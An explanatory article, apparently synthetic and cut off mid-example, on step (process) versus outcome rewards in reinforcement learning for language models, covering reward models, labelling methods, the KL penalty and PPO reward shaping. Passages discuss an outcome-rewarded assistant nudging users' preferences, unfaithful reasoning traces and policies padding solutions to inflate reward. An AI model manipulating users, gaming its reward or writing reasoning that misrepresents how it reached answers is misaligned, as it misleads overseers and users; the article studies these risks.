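# Rewarding intermediate reasoning steps in language model training, and the role of the KL penalty

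## What are step rewards, and what could they improve?

A step reward, also called a process reward, is a numerical score for one intermediate step in a language model's written reasoning. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Developers use both in reinforcement learning, where a model produces text, receives scores for it, and becomes more likely to produce text similar to what scored well. Much of the research concerns mathematics, where a program can easily check a final number, but checking the steps before it takes a person or another model.

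### Training a model to reason in writing

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to probabilities over actions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that starts by flipping the heater on and off at random and, after many trials, ends up heating the room when it is cold. For a language model, the situation is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token or, in some papers, the next whole step.

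Models do better on many problems when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In one training problem, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. The worked solution converts 50 minutes to 5/6 of an hour and multiplies by 12 to get $10.

The usual first stage of training on such material is supervised fine-tuning. Trainers show the model problems with worked solutions and adjust its parameters to make each token of the solution more probable. Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ReFT* that the model sees only one way to reach each answer, because a dataset usually holds one worked solution per question. Their method runs supervised fine-tuning for a few passes over the data and then switches to reinforcement learning. The model writes its own solutions, a program compares the final answers with the known ones, and any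 solution that reaches the correct answer can earn the reward.

Rewards change the policy through the advantage. The return is the sum of rewards from a given point to the end of a solution, and the advantage of an action is its return minus the return expected at that point. A positive advantage makes the action's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Suppose a model writes four solutions to one problem, two right and two wrong, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.5, so the right solutions have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares answers to the same problem in roughly this way. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in ReFT, instead trains a separate value model to predict the return, and it limits how far each update can move the policy.

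As Lambert notes, algorithms without a value model typically give the same advantage to every token in a solution. With an outcome reward, training then raises the probability of every line in a solution that reaches the right answer, including any bad lines.

### Outcome and step rewards on one problem

Suppose a problem asks how many pens each pupil gets if a teacher buys 4 boxes of 12 pens, gives 18 to a colleague, and divides the rest equally among 5 pupils. The answer is 6. The table shows three possible solutions, with each step scored on its own arithmetic.

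| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 − 18 = 30 | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 4 × 12 = 46 | 46 − 18 = 30 | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| C | 4 × 12 = 48 | 48 − 18 = 30 | 30 ÷ 5 = 5 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

In Solution B, the multiplication result is two pens too low, and an error in the subtraction adds the two pens back. The errors cancel, so B gets the same outcome reward as A. Solution C gets no outcome reward because of a slip at the end, even though its first two lines are correct. Step rewards score each line separately, so they distinguish all three solutions.

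Cases like B do occur. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One of the models, trained by reinforcement on final answers alone, was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day. It correctly got 6 masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the right answer, 12. The researchers chose this example because its reasoning was bad, so it shows that such solutions exist but not how common they are.

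A program can compute an outcome reward directly when it has the correct answer to hand. Researchers also train models to predict the scores:

- An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution reaches the correct final answer. In Uesato and colleagues' version it makes a prediction after every step, but the training label for every step is the same: did this whole solution end in the right answer?
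- A process reward model (PRM) scores each step in light of the problem and the steps before it. Human annotators supplied the labels for the early ones.

Labelling rules differ in how they treat steps after a mistake, which affects B. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, then labelled every step from that point on as incorrect, so the last line of B would get 0 under their rule even though 30 ÷ 5 is 6. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave their process model no labels beyond the first incorrect step. They argue that this makes the comparison between outcome and process labels cleaner, because on a wrong solution both show that a mistake exists, and the process label adds only its location.

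Their main argument for step feedback is that a model learns more from being shown which line went wrong than from being shown only that something did. They also say that people find step feedback easier to interpret, and that it directly rewards reasoning a human has endorsed. They call solutions like B "false positives" and say these corrupt an ORM's training labels, because an automatic answer check marks them as correct.

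Uesato and colleagues also argue, on safety grounds, that a system rewarded for an eventual result has a reason to interfere with how people measure that result. For instance, an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction might nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, an action earns no extra reward when users' preferences later change. Experiments on grade-school arithmetic can't test this argument, and they present it as a motivation without experimental support.

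The obvious objection to step rewards is their cost. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, observe that step labels need skilled annotators, and that a learned reward model carries its annotators' biases and may diverge from actual correctness. Checking only the final answer avoids both problems, but the reward is sparse. The model gets one number at the end of a long text and has to learn which of several hundred tokens were responsible.

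The difference between the two approaches may also be larger outside mathematics. Wrong steps in a math problem usually lead to wrong answers, so rewarding correct answers already discourages wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues expect this link to be weaker in other domains, where undesirable behaviour can help produce a highly rated result.

### What "partial reward" can mean

Papers use "partial reward" and similar phrases for any credit short of full success, and this covers some quite different things.

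One kind of step reward gives credit for a correct step. A PRM's labels normally record this correctness, but Lambert cautions that a correct step need not mean the model is on the right path. For example, "48 is an even number" is true of the pens but doesn't bring the model closer to 6. Partly for this reason, Lightman and colleagues gave their annotators a neutral label for steps that are technically valid but poor suggestions.

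Another kind of step reward gives credit for progress, meaning an increase in the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. An ORM's score after each step estimates that chance. An incorrect step can greatly increase it. In solution B, a policy that usually subtracts correctly would have a poor chance of reaching 6 after writing 46, but an excellent chance after writing that 30 pens remain. If each step's reward were the change in that chance, the second error would earn a large reward because it undoes the damage of the first.

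A learned score may not fit neatly into either category. On GSM8K, the ORM of Uesato and colleagues agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the outcome labels it was trained to predict on only 77%. They suggest this is because recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally, and they warn that the result may not carry over to other domains.

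A step reward can also measure progress against a particular worked solution instead of the answer. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the policy the correct answer, have it generate reference solutions, and keep the best one. Each later step earns reward according to how much the text so far raises the probability of writing some remaining part of that reference.

The last sense is credit for a wrong answer in the right form, and it has nothing to do with steps. In ReFT, every token before the end of the solution receives a task reward of 0. At the end the program extracts an answer and assigns

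- 1 if the answer is correct,
- 0.1 if it is wrong but numeric,
- 0 if no answer can be found.

Luong and colleagues give the 0.1 partial reward only on datasets where all answers are numbers. It is meant to make the reward less sparse, so that a model that rarely answers correctly can still learn to finish with a number. Xi and colleagues use the same rule in their method, R³, with 0.1 on SVAMP (another set of arithmetic word problems) and 0.2 on GSM8K.

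Under this rule solution C gets 0.1, and so would a page of nonsense that ends with "the answer is 5". A solution with two perfect lines that breaks off before giving an answer gets 0. An experiment that uses this reward therefore provides no evidence about rewarding reasoning steps. R³ does aim for something like step-level feedback, although it rewards only the final answer. It starts the model partway through a correct worked solution, close to the end at first and then further back. If the model fails with only one step left to write, the error is in that step.

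### The KL penalty and the reference model

Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a model that already writes fluent text and has broad knowledge. The reward measures one narrow property of that text, and optimizing strongly for it can damage the model's other abilities. Lambert's examples of such damage include repeated text, sudden switches of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in wildly incorrect answers.

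To limit this, trainers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the supervised fine-tuned one, as a reference model. They then penalize the policy for drifting away from the reference model, measuring the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over text that the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that text and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

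Suppose only two continuations are possible after "4 × 12 =", namely 48 and 46, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives 0.9 to 48 and 0.1 to 46. The KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

The KL divergence is multiplied by a coefficient, β, and the result is subtracted from the reward. Luong and colleagues set β to 0.05 for solutions in ordinary language, which makes the penalty at this point about 0.018, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although people in the field often call it one.

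The KL penalty is the same if the policy moves the wrong way, to 0.9 for 46 and 0.1 for 48, because it depends on how far the probabilities have moved, not on whether the text is correct. It can still slow the drift towards text that is improbable under the reference model. According to Lambert, many recent recipes for training reasoning models leave the penalty out.

### Accuracy, soundness and faithfulness

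Claims that step rewards "improve reasoning" can refer to three separate outcomes.

Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the model gives the correct answer. It is the easiest metric to compute, and most papers report it.

Soundness is whether the written steps are correct and support the answer. Uesato and colleagues measure the lack of soundness with trace error. Among solutions with a correct final answer, this is the share in which human annotators find at least one wrong step. They exclude solutions with wrong answers because a tutoring program can discard those automatically, whereas a bad explanation that ends in a correct answer is likely to reach the student. Solution B counts as both accurate and a trace error.

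Faithfulness is whether the written steps reflect what led the model to its answer. It can't be judged from the text alone. Uesato and colleagues warned that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network and that a written trace need not represent it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when the prompt affects the answer directly, bypassing the steps, however plausible they look.

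One way to test for this is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) builds this test into its definition of faithfulness. In the pens problem, an experimenter could replace "30" in the second step with "35" and let the model continue. If the model now answers 7, its answer depends on the written step, but if it still answers 6, it got that number from something other than the written step.

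So a trace can be sound but unfaithful. If the prompt contains a stray note giving the answer as 6, a model might copy that number but still write out solution A. Every line would be correct, but the model would not have used them to get its answer. A trace can also be faithful but unsound. A model might write 4 × 12 = 46, subtract 18 to get 28, divide by 5, and answer 5.6, with the multiplication error being the real cause of the wrong answer. The judge instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual traces, state that a trace with errors may be a truthful record of flawed reasoning, and that a fully correct trace may have played no causal part in the answer.

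In Solution B, the model may have made two independent mistakes that happened to cancel, or it may have had the answer from the start and written a second line that would lead to it. A PRM given only the text would receive the same two wrong lines in both cases.

A correct answer also doesn't establish that the reasoning behind it is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared unfaithfulness scores for correct and incorrect answers and found no consistently clear association across the datasets and models it covered.

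Several papers use "faithfulness" in other senses. The "Path Faithfulness Reward" of Zhong and colleagues measures agreement with a reference solution, which is closer to soundness, and a model could score well on it even if its answer didn't come from the steps it wrote. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) defines a model as unfaithful when it gives the correct answer after a wrong or contradictory trace. By that definition, solution B is unfaithful regardless of where the 6 came from.

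## Where do the scores for intermediate steps come from?

Most step scores come from a PRM, which is usually an ordinary language model with a different last layer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, took models already fine-tuned for mathematics, removed the layer that predicts the next token, and put in a small network that outputs a single number. They read off that number at the last token of each step. Training moves the number, r, towards a label, y, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, by minimizing the loss

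−[y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r)].

For a step labeled 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30.

In this setup, the meaning of "good" depends on where the labels came from. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) therefore distinguishes the type of reward model from the type of supervision. Researchers can train a PRM using only final-answer checks, as several of the methods below do.

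### Human annotators

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution and gave them the reference solution from GSM8K. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the correct solution could no longer be reached without undoing it. The second condition covers steps whose arithmetic is correct. In the pens problem, "48 + 18 = 66" is a true equation, but it adds the colleague's 18 pens instead of subtracting them, and the model would have to reverse it to get to 6.

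The researchers had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions to 530 problems after discarding about 20% of their data, either because an annotator agreed too rarely with the others or because annotators had flagged the problem as ambiguous. To get the most from their budget, they annotated only problems where the supervised model's most common answer was wrong. The dataset was still small, so they started the PRM from the parameters of their ORM, which means it had learned from outcome labels before it was trained on step labels.

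Lightman and colleagues collected a far larger set, PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels for steps in solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They mostly showed annotators solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

Their main experiment tested how well a PRM chooses among finished solutions. A generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM scored every step, and the researchers multiplied each solution's step scores together and took the answer from the solution with the highest product. That answer was correct on 78% of problems, compared with 72% when an ORM chose the solution and 70% for a majority vote. This is good evidence that a PRM can pick out correct solutions from a fixed generator. However, the researchers did not train the generator by reinforcement learning on these scores, so the experiment does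 not show what happens when the generator changes in response to them. In that case, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns, the text a PRM scores may differ from the text it was trained on.

Because human labels are slow and costly to collect, most later work has looked for a substitute.

### Rollouts from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a language model that they call a completer. They cut a solution off after a given step and have the completer finish it N times. Each of these continuations is a rollout. A program then compares the N final answers with the known one. The researchers define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate it in two ways:

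- The hard estimate is 1 if at least one of the N rollouts reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
- The soft estimate is the number of correct rollouts divided by N.

Suppose a model writes 4 × 12 = 46 in the pens problem, and the completer continues from there eight times. In five rollouts it uses 46 and gets a wrong answer. In the other three it corrects the product and reaches the correct answer, 6. The soft estimate is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard estimate is 1, so the wrong step gets the same hard label that 4 × 12 = 48 would get.

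The opposite error, giving a correct step a hard label of 0, is also common on difficult problems. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail, and the step is labeled 0, with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If the completer also recovers from some wrong step 10% of the time, that step gets a hard label of 1 in about 57% of cases. The label depends on how likely the completer is to finish correctly, which is only partly determined by whether the step is correct.

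Labelling steps with rollouts doesn't require people to read the steps, but it does require known final answers and considerable computation. Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, which left them with about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) also used 15 solutions per problem and eight rollouts per step. With these settings, a solution with six intermediate steps needs 48 rollouts, so 15 such solutions to one problem need 720. Some later methods organize the rollouts as a tree search, so that solutions share their early steps. *MM-PRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for mathematics problems with images, describes this as the most effective automatic approach for long solutions.

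Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of quality adds some noise, but found the labels useful both for ranking solutions and as rewards in training. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, were more critical. They had trained their own PRM on rollout labels for about 500,000 problems and were disappointed with it, so they compared sources of labels by training PRMs on two sets of rollout labels, on a language model's verdicts, and on PRM800K. They tested each PRM in two ways.

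In the best-of-8 test, the PRM chooses one of eight solutions to each problem, and the metric is how often the chosen answer is correct, averaged over seven benchmarks. In ProcessBench, the PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often it finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it judges a correct one to be error-free.

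| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, data of Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, data of Zhang and colleagues | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same 860,000 solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Training on human labels gave by far the best error detection and used the least data, even though the annotators had labelled only solutions to MATH problems and the test included harder ones. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the larger rollout set found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 46% of correct ones. The PRM trained on the data of Wang and colleagues accepted 95% of correct solutions there, but located the error in only 4% of flawed ones.

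The ranking reverses in the best-of-8 column, where the PRM trained on the larger rollout set scores highest. The gaps are small, though, and a majority vote among the eight answers beat all four PRMs with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions like B in the pens problem, which have a correct answer but faulty steps. A PRM should give such solutions low scores, but it loses points for doing so in a test that only checks answers. ProcessBench contains 521 of these solutions. The PRM trained on the data of Wang and colleagues caught the error in 4% of them on average across the four source datasets, and the one trained on PRM800K caught it in 38%.

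They also checked which step received the lowest score from several published PRMs. For four of the PRMs, it was the final step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Tuning a PRM for best-of-N accuracy can apparently make it work much like an ORM.

To fix this, they kept only the solutions on which the rollouts and a language model judge agreed about the location of the error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and the PRM trained on them matched the one trained on the judge's verdicts for the full set. Soft labels were no better than hard ones before filtering and clearly worse after it. The researchers suggest that soft labels lower the target for many correct steps, and that eight rollouts are too few for a precise estimate. Results got worse when they required more successful rollouts for a positive label.

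With this filter and a larger dataset, their 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench. Several of the same researchers had created ProcessBench, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. This overlap matters little for the comparison of label sources, because the researchers trained all four PRMs in that comparison themselves and the human-labelled data came from elsewhere.

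### Model judges and deterministic checkers

A language model can also judge the steps directly when given the problem and solution and asked to check each line. Like a human annotator, it assesses whether each step is correct, and it needs one reading of the solution instead of dozens of rollouts. Researchers can use its verdicts as scores or, as Zhang and colleagues did, as labels for training a PRM that takes less compute to run. *VeriGate* distinguishes discriminative PRMs, which output a score, from generative PRMs, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict and are therefore more like a language model judge.

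The quality of the labels depends on the judge. Among the prompted models Zhang and colleagues tested, F1 ranged from 45.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct to 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, both from 2024. The o1-mini score was well above that of every PRM they tested. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) likewise reports that the PRMs of the time generalized poorly beyond GSM8K and MATH and did worse than prompted critics. But a judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy will approve them.

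Deterministic checkers score steps without relying on judgment. A program will reject "4 × 12 = 46" every time. The difficulty is turning free text into claims that a program can check. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes the model to write in a fixed format, in which each claim has a predictable place. For chess, the model states such things as which piece a move captures and how likely each side is to win after it. Simple parsing rules extract these claims, and a program compares them with the rules of the game or with the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. Each claim gets a score between 0 and 1. The paper applies the same idea to arithmetic in GSM8K, and uses the scores as rewards alongside a reward for the correct answer.

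Formal logic allows stricter checking of steps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* includes a short proof that A → (B → A) is always true, in which every line names the rule and the earlier lines it relies on, so a program can check whether each line follows. Kim and colleagues point out that much reasoning doesn't fit naturally into a formal language like this.

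These checks are easy to run once the format exists, and a passing score clearly means that the claim agrees with an external reference. However, they miss anything outside the claim. An arithmetic checker would accept "48 + 18 = 66", because rejecting it requires understanding what happened to the 18 pens. An earlier shortcut, which labelled steps by comparing the results of intermediate calculations as strings of text, had a related weakness. Uesato and colleagues found that human labels produced a better PRM.

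### PRMs without step labels or answer checks

Rollouts don't need human step labels, but they still require known answers. The same is true of methods that learn from outcome labels and compute a step's score from the ratio of the probabilities two models assign to it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a PRM without step or outcome labels, using what a language model already encodes about correct and incorrect reasoning.

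They insert a plus sign after each step up to some point and a minus sign after the next one, as if someone had marked the solution and found the first error there. Then they look at how probable the language model finds these marks. For a candidate error at step j, the score is

ln P(minus after step j) + the sum of ln P(plus after step t) over all earlier steps t.

Solution C is correct until it claims that 30 ÷ 5 = 5. Suppose the language model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after the three steps. The probability of an error at step 3 is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. This is higher than the probability of an error at step 1 (0.1), an error at step 2 (0.18) or no error (0.216), so step 3 gets the highest score.

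This is a form of model judging when it is used on one solution at a time. The researchers' new step is to put several solutions with their candidate marks into one long text and score them together, so the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The joint score can become very high when all solutions carry the same mark, regardless of where the errors are, so the researchers had to add a correction. They then train a PRM, built on the same language model, to propose error positions with high joint scores. After training, the PRM scores solutions one at a time like any other PRM.

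They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the language model and took the solutions from PRM800K without the human labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on those labels. On ProcessBench, the average F1 over the four datasets was about 48, up from 37 when the same language model judged each solution separately. Zhang and colleagues got a higher score, 56.5, from a smaller model specialized in mathematics, using PRM800K's human labels.

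In a best-of-8 test on three benchmarks, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% and the version with human labels 60.0%. Gadetsky and colleagues take this as a sign that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely. But all ten supervised and unsupervised PRMs, including the ones trained on rollouts, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, and changing the random seed often moved the result on a single benchmark by about as much. So the test could hardly have shown a difference between good and bad labels. Their reinforcement learning experiments, which also use these scores as rewards, are a harder test.

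An unsupervised PRM scores each step by how plausible it is according to the language model. If that model consistently makes a mistake, training provides no outside information to correct it.

### Correct so far, likely to succeed, or raising the chance

Human annotators and model judges assess whether the solution is correct so far. Rollouts estimate how likely it is to succeed from that point. A third option is to score the change in that likelihood. The table compares the three for some possible steps in the pens problem. All the chances of success are made up for illustration, including the policy's 0.70 chance before it writes anything.

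| Step | Correct so far | Chance of success after it | Change in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| "48 is an even number", written after 4 × 12 = 48 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 × 12 = 46 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 46 − 18 = 30, written after 4 × 12 = 46 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.70 |

The difference affects even simple uses of the scores, such as ranking solutions. If each score is the probability that one particular step is correct, multiplying the scores gives a sensible score for the whole solution. Rollout scores already reflect the chance of reaching a correct final answer, so multiplying them counts that chance several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the score of the last step worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

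Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make the case for scoring the change, which they call progress. They write Q for the chance that a policy reaches the correct answer if it continues after a given step. The progress of step h is then

A = Q(after step h) − Q(after step h − 1),

which is the step's advantage when only the final answer earns a reward.

Their argument begins with beam search, a procedure that extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps only the most promising ones. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and a step in another partial solution raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by Q, the chance of success after the step, favors the first because 0.55 is higher, even though that step reduced the chance by 0.05 and the other increased it by 0.20. Q mixes the quality of the step with the quality of everything before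 it, so when computing power is limited, the search drops partial solutions that were improving. The researchers score a step by Q + αA instead, where A is the progress made by the step and α sets its weight.

They also argue that the success chances for A should come from a different policy, called the prover. Q in the sum still refers to the policy in training. If A referred to that policy too, it would add nothing to reinforcement learning, because a standard update on the final-answer reward already uses the policy's own advantages. A very weak prover doesn't help, because it fails from nearly everywhere, so A is close to 0 for almost every step. A is also close to 0 with a very strong prover, because it can solve the problem whether the policy has just made a useful calculation or merely restated the question.

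One way to get a suitable prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct. If the policy's own chance is Q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Take two steps after which the policy would succeed with chances of 0.1 and 0.2:

- With K = 1 the gap between them is 0.10.
- With K = 4 the chances are 0.34 and 0.59, and the gap grows to about 0.25.
- With K = 32 they are 0.97 and almost 1, and the gap shrinks to 0.03.

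In beam search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Setlur and colleagues got the best results at K = 4, ahead of both 2 and 32. The prover can even be weaker than the policy. A 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for a 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model itself. According to their theoretical analysis, a good prover's progress scores must vary enough between the policy's possible steps and not conflict too much with the policy's own advantages. The proof assumes that the exact chances of success are known, which they aren't in practice.

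The chances are estimated from rollouts, and the difference between two estimates is noisier than either one. If the true chance is 0.5 both before and after a step, each estimate from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is larger than the +0.20 score of the helpful step above. The researchers train a model on many such estimates, which averages out some of the noise. They found it better to cover more solutions when the budget was small and to run more rollouts from each step when it was larger. They report gains in search and reinforcement learning.

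Rewarding progress also serves a different purpose from rewarding correctness. Setlur and colleagues want step rewards to help a model reach correct final answers more often, and they argue that the model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while it searches for one. Zhang and colleagues hold that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a value model should estimate future success.

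## How does a step score enter a PPO update?

PPO needs a reward for every token, but a PRM gives only one score per step. The trainer therefore has to decide which token gets each score, how much the final answer counts, and how much to subtract for drift from the reference model. One training iteration goes like this:

1. The current policy writes one or more solutions to each problem in a batch.
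2. A program splits each solution into steps.
3. The PRM scores every step, and an answer checker scores the final answer.
4. The trainer combines these scores with the KL penalty into a reward for every token.
5. A value model predicts the return from each token onwards, and the trainer uses the predictions to turn rewards into advantages.
6. The trainer updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss and moves the value model's predictions towards the actual returns. The next iteration starts with fresh solutions from the new policy.

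Batch sizes vary a lot. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small Qwen models with step rewards. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, each batch had 1,024 questions with eight solutions per question. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on scores for whole responses, and each batch had 64 prompts with one response per prompt. Generating the responses took more than 95% of their training time.

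### Splitting a solution into steps

Gao and colleagues list three ways to find the end of a step: rules that detect it in ordinary text, a strict output format that the policy has to follow, and special tokens that mark it. Outside mathematics there may be no natural steps, so researchers use grammatical units. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a standard language-processing library to split answers to factual questions into sentences, which they then split at commas and semicolons. Their annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim, which is a good reason to score fixed units.

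*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) instead trains a reward model to score segments of text, each chosen to express a complete thought. Its PPO experiments cover dialogue and instruction following, so they don't show whether such segments suit mathematical reasoning.

The total reward depends on where the step boundaries fall. Suppose a PRM gives three steps the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 2.0. If a different rule split the first step in two and the PRM gave each half 0.9, the total would be 2.9 for the same text. A strict format reduces this problem only if the policy can't vary the number of steps.

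### A reward for every token

Gao and colleagues write the quantity that training should maximize as

J(θ) = E[ α · (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) + C − β · ln( π_θ(s | q) / π_ref(s | q) ) ].

The symbols are as follows:

- q is the problem and s is a solution with K steps and T tokens.
- θ stands for the policy's parameters, and E is the average over problems and over the solutions the policy writes for them.
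- pₖ is the PRM's score for step k, and α is the weight on step scores.
- C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- π_θ(s | q) is the probability that the policy gives to the whole solution, and π_ref(s | q) is the probability that the reference model gives to it.
- β is the KL coefficient.

The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. The trainer can therefore charge each token for its own share of the drift. Let aₜ be the token at position t and cₜ the problem plus all the tokens before it. The reward for token t is the sum of

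- α · pₖ, if the token is the last one of step k,
- C, if it is the last token of the solution,
- −β · ln( π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | cₜ) ), for every token.

Most tokens receive only the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues use a more general form with several reward models, each with its own weight and unit of text to score. In their question-answering experiments, the policy receives a relevance score after each part of a sentence, a factuality score after each sentence, and a completeness score at the very end. They treat the KL penalty as a constant when computing the gradient, like the other rewards, so it changes the policy only through the advantages.

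As an illustration, suppose a solution has the three scores from above and a wrong final answer, so C is 0. Let α be 1, and let the log-ratios of the tokens in each step add up to 5, 2 and 10 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. If the step with 10 nats has 50 tokens, the policy makes each token, on average, about 1.2 times as probable as the reference model does.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
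|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Summed log-ratio | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Net reward, β = 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.10 |
| Return, β = 0.04 | 1.32 | 0.62 | −0.10 |
| Net reward, β = 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −1.70 |
| Return, β = 0.2 | −1.40 | −1.30 | −1.70 |

The net reward of step 1 at the lower β is 0.9 − 0.04 × 5 = 0.70. The return from step 1 is the sum of the net rewards of all three steps, 0.70 + 0.72 − 0.10 = 1.32. Both values of β come from published experiments. *Math-Shepherd*, which gives its PRM's score as a reward at the end of each step, sets β to 0.04. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) found that 0.2 worked best in its setup.

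At β = 0.04, this wrong solution has a return of 1.32, more than the 1 a correct solution would get from its final answer alone. At β = 0.2, its return is negative, but only because of the KL penalty. A correct solution with the same scores and log-ratios would also have a negative return, −0.40.

### Weighing steps against the answer

A positive return for a wrong solution can be appropriate, since its first two steps may deserve credit. It becomes a problem when wrong solutions receive more reward than correct ones. With equal weights on step scores and the final answer, two extra steps scored 0.9 each add 1.8, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

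Gao and colleagues gave the correct answer five times the weight of a step score and set β to 0.1. With these settings, the example solution would have a return of 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3, or 5.3 if its answer were correct. A wrong solution would need six extra steps scored 0.9 to make up the difference. This margin is safer, but a sum of positive scores has no upper limit, so a policy can still raise its return by padding its solutions with easy steps.

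Ivison and colleagues guard against long outputs differently, by giving a reward of −10 to any response that reaches the length limit before it is finished. This would outweigh many step scores, but it doesn't penalize padding that stays within the limit.

### From rewards to advantages

Suppose that in the β = 0.04 case the value model predicts returns of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 just before the three steps. Subtracting these from the actual returns gives advantages of

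- 1.32 − 1.0 = 0.32 for step 1,
- 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12 for step 2,
- −0.10 − 0.2 = −0.30 for step 3.

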